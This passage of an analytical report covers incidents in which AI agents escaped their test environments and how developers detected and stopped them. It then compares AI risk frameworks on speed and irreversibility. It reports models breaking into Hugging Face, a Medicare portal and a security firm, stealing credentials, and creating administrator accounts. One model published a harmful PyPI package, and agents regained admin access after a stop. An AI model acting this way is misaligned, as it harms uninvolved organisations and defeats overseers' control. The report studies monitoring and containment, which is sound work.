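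The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic does not give the day, so its longest detection delay could be anywhere from 85 to 114 days. The later incidents are undated, so their delays are unknown. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

The evidence had been in Anthropic's records all along, and finding it took about a day once someone searched. The company says real-time monitoring of its test logs would have helped it find the problem sooner. OpenAI found the Medicare access in a similar search, also prompted by the intrusion at Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had missed its intruder, the other incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. OpenAI took 91 days to discover that an agent had spent test funds, a delay in the same range.

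| Incident | Developer noticed after | Victim knew after | How the victim found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | Probably 2 days or more | Its own monitoring |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 85 days | An email from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's earliest incident | 85 to 114 days | At least 88 to 117 days | Anthropic tried to notify all three victims |

Of the four victims for which it is known whether they noticed the intrusion, only Hugging Face did. The true share of victims that notice may be lower or higher, because the sample is tiny and excludes incidents that neither side has noticed.

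In one of the three attacks, the model concluded that its target was real and stopped. An older model reached the same conclusion in each of four runs but continued anyway. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, but since the older model continued, developers can hardly rely on a model to stop itself.

### A harmful package that ran on 15 systems

In one of the incidents, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, a public repository of code for the Python programming language. PyPI's own security systems removed the package automatically after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

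The package was therefore available to download for about an hour, although Anthropic did not know it existed. Anthropic itself took far longer than that to detect the incident, unless it happened just before the review.

One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained credentials from that system and used them to enter more of the company's infrastructure. Removing the package prevented further downloads but did not end the intrusion.

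The package did not copy itself. At the same rate, it would have reached about 150 systems after ten hours online. A worm that infected 15 systems in the first hour and then doubled its total every hour would have reached 7,680 in the same time.

### Faster alerts, by OpenAI's own account

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since July. Business Today reports that, according to OpenAI, replaying the recorded activity through the new system produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and over 30 hours before the intrusion. OpenAI also says that when a model in training reached the internet in September, its monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) states that OpenAI says it can now stop a model's output in research work within 35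 seconds of an order.

The replay is the weakest of these as evidence, because OpenAI improved the system after learning what had happened. A little over 30 hours before the intrusion was late evening on 9 July, when the technical report places one of the escapes. But the agents had reached the internet almost two days before that. If the replay started from the later escape, it does not show how quickly the system would have reacted to the earlier one. A replay also cannot show what staff would have done with the alert.

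The September incident is better evidence because it happened live. According to the same Japanese report, OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours, so most of the exposure time came after a person had started looking. The 35-second stop shortens only the last step, after somebody decides to use it. Still, two and a half hours is about a hundredth of the time from 8 July until OpenAI began to stop its tests. The company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

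### What a harm that doubles would do in the same time

The table shows how large a harm of one unit would grow during each delay. The 53-minute doubling time is the upper limit from Palisade's simulation of self-copying programs.

| Delay | Doubling every 53 minutes | Doubling every day | Doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes: alert in OpenAI's replay | 1.5 | 1.01 | 1.005 |
| 2.5 hours: stop in September | 7 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
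| 58 hours: intrusion at Hugging Face | Out of targets | 5 | 1.7 |
| 11.7 days: from 8 July to OpenAI's stop | Out of targets | 3,400 | 15 |
| 54 days: OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare access | Out of targets | Out of targets | 260,000 |
| 84 days: OpenAI's email to Australia | Out of targets | Out of targets | 270 million |

A 30-minute alert would catch all three harms before they had doubled once, but it would come too late for a worm as fast as Slammer. Even in the 35 seconds needed to carry out a stop order, Slammer could grow from one machine to about 17.

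Catching a spread early helps only if someone acts on the alert. A harm that doubles every 53 minutes takes almost nine hours to grow from one copy to 1,000, so an alert after 30 minutes leaves more than eight hours to respond. If staff then took as long to respond as OpenAI did on 19 July, there would be about 117 copies when they began. If the harm doubled every three days instead, it would have grown by less than a tenth by then.

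OpenAI's monitoring covers work on its own systems, and its stop order cuts off models that run there. Neither would help against a copy on somebody else's computer, where defenders would depend on the owner noticing. Mandiant's median time to detect an intrusion is ten days, long enough for one copy to become about a thousand if the number doubles daily. A 30-minute alert is therefore most useful if it lets OpenAI stop the model before the first copy leaves the company's systems.

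### What stopping the agents did and did not undo

None of these incidents is known to have started a harm that kept copying itself. OpenAI's list of key events includes no agent that copied its own model to another machine, and Anthropic says none of its models copied themselves out of their tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or published packages. This check mattered because a poisoned package could have reached many programmers, as happened on npm.

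Stopping the tests did not remove all the material that agents had left in OpenAI's storage. On 19 July, agents running a different model used some of it to help them regain administrator access. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 file stores that agents had used to exchange messages. They also began fully rebuilding the affected systems.

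OpenAI then had to find every version of the research model behind most of the attack. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with that family of models. On 29 July, they shut down a version they had missed. Recalling a worm also requires finding every copy, but OpenAI was searching its own computers and could keep looking until it found the last one.

Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and advised its users to replace theirs as a precaution. It could not undo the agents' downloads of four private collections of code and a 731-megabyte private dataset. OpenAI knows about these copies and can delete those on its own systems, so Hugging Face has a better chance of limiting the damage than Grafana Labs had with an anonymous thief. But one agent also put a few rows of private data into a public dataset, and deleting those rows would not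 remove any copies visitors had already made.

Removing the harmful package from PyPI did not clean the 15 systems that had run it. The agent may also have written files to an internal government server in Australia, and investigators were still checking this in September.

Trust was harder to repair in Australia than at Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection the day it found it, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. The Australian government asked for urgent advice on whether the Medicare access had broken the law, and set up a taskforce whose findings will inform new AI legislation. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his "extreme concern" and complained about the late notice. OpenAI discovered the access after 54 days and could have warned Australia then, but did not do so for another 30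 days.

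## Rules that use speed and irreversibility as tests

Companies and regulators have written rules for deciding which risks from AI models to prioritize. Several of these rules consider how quickly a harm arrives and whether anyone can undo it, but they differ on whether its spread matters.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company prepares for severe harm from its models. By severe harm it means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI *tracks* a capability, which means that it tests for it before each major release and prepares safeguards, if the risk meets five criteria:

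1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can show how close a model comes to making the harm possible.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the level defined above.
4. Net new: with the tools of about 2021, people could not have caused it on that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

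OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, with informing this list. Meta's framework had four tests for a catastrophic outcome and, as in OpenAI's list, one was that the outcome be "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI added the requirement that a risk be measurable.

The fifth criterion uses "or", so a harm can meet it through speed alone or through the lack of a remedy alone. The table applies only that criterion to five kinds of harm, some of which would fail the other four criteria. The harm from Slammer, for example, was far from severe.

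| Harm | Felt immediately? | Inevitable for lack of a remedy? | Meets the fifth criterion? | Spreads by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas release like Bhopal's | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Worm as fast as Slammer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Influenza like that of 1977 | No | Yes, once widespread | Yes | Yes |
| SARS, caught early | No | No | No | Yes |
| Polluted groundwater | No | No | No | No |

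A harm can meet or fail the criterion whether or not it spreads. A bounded chemical attack, for example, meets it because the victims suffer at once. None of the five criteria concerns self-propagation.

The criterion also doesn't account for how long people had to act beforehand, because it applies once an outcome has occurred. A virus may take weeks to cause severe harm, while an automated weapon can fire within a minute. Both meet the criterion if they cause severe harm that nobody can remedy.

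"Irremediable" is ambiguous too. Nobody can remedy a death, so if the word refers to damage already done, every outcome with thousands of deaths meets the criterion. The criterion would then exclude only some injuries and economic losses. But OpenAI's definition refers to harm that is inevitable, which suggests harm still to come. On that reading, an anthrax release might not meet the criterion if doctors had enough antibiotics to treat people before they fell ill.

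### Chemical weapons, self-copying and persuasion

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the biological and chemical category, it prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the results to judge the whole category. These tests could miss the danger from a model that is much better at chemistry than at biology.

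Ranking threats by severity often gives the same order as ranking them by spread, because the initial supply of a contagious agent doesn't limit how many people it can harm. OpenAI mentions spread when it describes Critical, its highest level of biological risk. It compares the danger to that of the worst class of agents on a list by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and describes that class as deadly and easy to transmit. However, the class includes anthrax, which is not contagious.

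Self-copying is the AI capability most closely tied to spread, but OpenAI does not track it. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and obtain resources, and the framework lists it as a Research Category. OpenAI studies capabilities in this category but does not commit to testing for them at every release. It says it does not track this one because its account of how the harm would come about was not yet mature enough, a reason unrelated to speed or irreversibility.

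The gap is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's definition covers only replication that does not rely on a tracked capability. The programs in Palisade's experiments broke into each machine before copying anything to it, so OpenAI would probably count their spread under cybersecurity. A program that rented computers with money it earned would fall into the gap, and a model that was mediocre at breaking in but very good at setting up copies might too. Palisade measured this kind of progress in Claude Opus, and a threshold for attack skill would not detect it.

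OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. It says the risk does not fit the criteria, without naming the one it fails, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. Persuasion could plausibly fail the fifth criterion, since a campaign of false messages usually works over weeks and other people can answer it, but an election decided by such a campaign would be hard to rerun.

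Persuasion reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it.

The legal document also sets a much lower threshold for harm, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The 66 traced deaths from the Sverdlovsk anthrax release would exceed that threshold but fall far short of the thousands of victims in the Preparedness Framework, while the Tokyo sarin attack would meet neither threshold.

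### The critics' case

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI has downgraded or excluded key areas of risk, including persuasion. Thezvi acknowledges that other AI companies share some of these faults, but that does not reduce the danger.

OpenAI says its high bar lets it give the most severe risks the attention they deserve, and that its wider safety work covers many lesser ones. This defense is reasonable for persuasion if the other safeguards work. It is less convincing for self-copying, which OpenAI set aside because it did not fully understand the threat, not because the harm would be small.

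Another critic, ailabwatch, argues in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the 2025 version is clearly better than the previous one but "totally inadequate", especially for misalignment (when a model acts on aims its developers did not intend). The new version does cover misaligned models used inside the company, but OpenAI does not say how certain it must be that a safeguard works, so ailabwatch does not consider the framework much of a commitment.

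*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also points out that only cybersecurity capabilities trigger safeguards against a misaligned model. For biological capabilities, OpenAI requires protection against theft of the model and against people who misuse it. Neither requirement is designed to stop a model from starting an outbreak by itself. OpenAI mentions requiring safeguards against misalignment more widely only as a possible response if models become able to carry out long series of harmful actions without human direction.

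Adding a sixth criterion for spread would not answer these objections, because OpenAI could track every self-propagating harm and still promise too little about what it would do.

### The revision announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, a month after learning that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions plans to involve external organisations but gives no publication date for the revised framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the existing framework dated from 2023. OpenAI introduced the five criteria in April 2025.

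The revised framework does not appear to have come out by 18 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company still used the April 2025 version on 1 September, when it classified its model Astra as the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's working rules changed sooner and deal with speed more directly than the fifth criterion. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an urgent alert to its safety, security and research teams. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity.

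If both targets are met, about an hour passes between the system detecting the activity and the pause. A harm that doubled every 53 minutes would slightly more than double in that time. The new procedure also requires OpenAI's staff to pause if they cannot rule out a breach, whereas in June they saw an alert and let the test continue.

Staff may still miss the targets. In the September incident, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, so either the 30-minute limit did not apply to that alert or the teams exceeded it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

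In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models with no live internet access. It tests these closed systems by having its strongest models try to break out of them. As long as the barriers hold, a late alert matters less, because a harmful process cannot reach outside computers before anyone responds.

### The EU's separate characteristics

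The European Union treats speed, spread and irreversibility separately. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its Code of Practice, gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers systemic risks, which come from the most capable models, significantly affect the European market and can spread widely through products built on them.

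Appendix 1.2.2 lists six characteristics that contribute to such a risk. Two of them are that the risk grows with a model's capabilities and with the number of people it reaches. Another is that a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm. The other three concern what happens once something goes wrong:

- High velocity: the harm can arrive quickly enough to outpace measures against it.
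- Compounding or cascading: it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- Difficult or impossible to reverse: it causes lasting changes that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair, or that are permanent.

| Question about a harm | OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Does it arrive fast? | One of two ways to meet the fifth criterion | A separate characteristic |
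| Can anyone undo it? | The other way to meet the fifth criterion | A separate characteristic |
| Does it trigger further harm? | No criterion | A separate characteristic |
| What if every answer favours safety? | OpenAI does not track the capability | The risk can still count as systemic |

The EU's definition of speed is the more useful one because it compares the harm with the response. Code Red did not spread instantly, but it spread much faster than owners patched their machines. A filter already in place could have stopped even Slammer, which spread faster than Code Red.

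"Compounding or cascading" is close to self-propagation but broader. It covers chain reactions, such as an epidemic or an exchange of missiles in which each strike provokes another. It also covers a bounded accident that causes a different kind of harm, such as a gas leak that forces a power station to close. A developer could therefore apply this characteristic to a chemical release without claiming that the poisoning would spread indefinitely from person to person.

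The Code does not specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs or how much each one counts, so two companies could examine the same risk and disagree. It reduces this problem by naming four risks that every signatory has to consider: weapons such as biological and chemical ones, loss of control, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. Its description of loss of control includes self-replication. Signatories therefore have to consider self-replication, which OpenAI left in a lesser category in 2025, and persuasion, which OpenAI dropped.

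The two documents also differ on uncertainty. Under OpenAI's framework, a capability that nobody can yet measure rigorously stays in a Research Category. Under the European Commission's text, the precautionary principle applies to risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and developers should take current trends into account. The European approach seems safer for something that keeps doubling, because people may not be able to measure it until well after it has started.

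OpenAI is more cautious about capabilities it already tracks. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

### Loss of control that people can contain, and loss that they cannot

The EU's phrase "difficult or impossible to reverse" covers two situations that Stix and colleagues separate in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. Loss of control is *bounded* if people can still contain the situation at high cost, and *strict* if they cannot contain it at all. "Bounded" describes whether the situation can be contained, not how much harm it does. An AI program that copies itself could therefore be a bounded loss of control if owners eventually managed to clean every machine, whatever harm it had done by then.

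Planners can reduce the harm from a bounded loss of control by paying for containment equipment, trained staff and spare computers, but only prevention helps with a strict one. OpenAI's phrase "lack of feasible measures" leaves the boundary between the two unclear, because a measure that costs $100 billion may be feasible for a government but impossible for a company.

While a spread is under way, people may not know which kind they face. When officials in Beijing began quarantining the contacts of SARS patients, they could not have known that the outbreak would end. Before the eradication campaign, a reasonable observer could have called smallpox impossible to contain. Delay can also turn a bounded loss of control into a strict one, because a program becomes harder to recall as it reaches more machines.

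The two categories fit a gas release less well, because the gas may kill thousands of people and then disperse, leaving nothing to contain. A rule based only on containment would rank such a release too low, but OpenAI's fifth criterion would include it.

### What waiting is worth when a mistake is permanent

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why a permanent step deserves extra caution. They considered whether to develop a natural area when people might later learn more about the value of preserving it. Because the area cannot be restored once it is built on, waiting keeps both options open. Comparing only building now with never building leaves out the value of deciding later with better information, so it makes building look too attractive. The argument holds even for people who do not dislike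 risk.

The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. Suppose a release has a 90% chance of being safe and would then bring a gain of 10. Otherwise it does harm. The developer can also wait for tests that give a definite answer, but by then a safe release would bring a gain of only 6. If the tests show that the release would be harmful, the developer cancels it and gains nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

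0.9 × 6 = 5.4

The value of releasing now depends on whether the developer can recall a bad release.

| If the release turns out badly | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The developer recalls it at a loss of 5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 | 5.4 |
| Nobody can recall it and it costs 80 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1 | 5.4 |

The developer should release now if recall is possible, and otherwise wait. A developer that compared releasing now only with never releasing would make the error that Arrow and Fisher identified, and release even without recall because 1 is more than 0.

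A model that runs on its developer's servers is closer to the first row, because the developer can switch it off, although that would not stop a worm the model had already started. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot get them back. OpenAI's framework counts releasing weights as a significant change that can require a new assessment, even for a model already in use.

A release is worth more risk if the model can be recalled. In that case, releasing now is the better choice as long as the chance of a bad release is below 44%. If nobody can recall the model, and the gains and losses are the same, the chance has to be below about 5%.

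When a harm spreads, the size of the loss depends on exposure time. Suppose the loss is 5 if the developer recalls the release on the first day, and it doubles every three days. It reaches 80 after 12 days. Waiting to release is better if the loss would exceed 36, so releasing now makes sense only if the developer can detect the problem and recall the release within about eight and a half days. If the loss doubled every 53 minutes, the developer would have about two and a half hours.

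The example assumes that waiting shows for certain whether a release is harmful. If the tests found only some of the harmful releases, waiting would be worth less. In the case without recall, the tests would have to catch at least 45% of harmful releases for waiting to be better, even if they never rejected a safe one. A delay that produces no new information only reduces the gain.

### Spreading harm, precaution and the cost of delay

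Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues made a stronger argument in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They separate harm that stays local from harm that can spread through a whole system and end in ruin, which they define as a loss with no recovery. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm. Where ruin is possible, they oppose an action unless its safety is nearly certain, and they place the burden of proof on those who propose it.

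One of their reasons is that averages stop being meaningful after ruin. In the release example, a developer who loses 80 can in principle make up for it with gains from other releases, but if a release ended civilisation, there would be no later gains to offset the loss.

Another reason is that small risks add up over many releases, as they do over many laboratory leaks. But the total can stay small if people learn from each release. If the risk started at 1% and halved with each release, the total would never exceed 2%.

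Taleb and colleagues thought genetically modified crops could spread harm worldwide, but considered the harm from nuclear power more limited and better understood. Their general argument does not show that such crops could cause ruin, and many scientists reject that claim.

Spread is also an imperfect sign of ruin. Slammer and the 1977 influenza virus spread around the world without causing anything close to ruin. A large enough stockpile can threaten ruin without spreading, as nuclear arsenals do. Still, Taleb and colleagues establish that a low probability and a good record are not enough reassurance when one failure could spread without limit.

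Sunstein objects that almost every choice is irreversible in some respect, including the choice to delay. If a regulator holds back a useful medicine for a year, the deaths of patients who needed it are as irreversible as deaths from its side effects. A rule against all irreversible steps would therefore forbid both approving the medicine and waiting.

This means irreversibility fails as a test on its own, but Arrow and Fisher's argument still holds because their method can count permanent losses from both waiting and releasing. In the example without recall, waiting permanently gives up an expected gain of 3.6 but avoids an expected harm of 8, so waiting is better by 4.4. If the delay also caused other permanent harm greater than 4.4, releasing at once would be better.

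The objection has less force against Taleb and colleagues when delay does limited harm and the action could start something that spreads and that nobody can stop. If a company postpones a new AI model by three months, it may lose revenue and its customers may lose useful work, but those losses do not spread on their own.

Delay can also cause harm that spreads. Suppose regulators spend four more weeks testing a vaccine while an epidemic doubles every week. By the end, 16 times as many people are catching the disease each week as at the start. Either waiting or releasing a faulty vaccine could do harm on a large scale, so regulators would have to compare how likely and how large each harm is.
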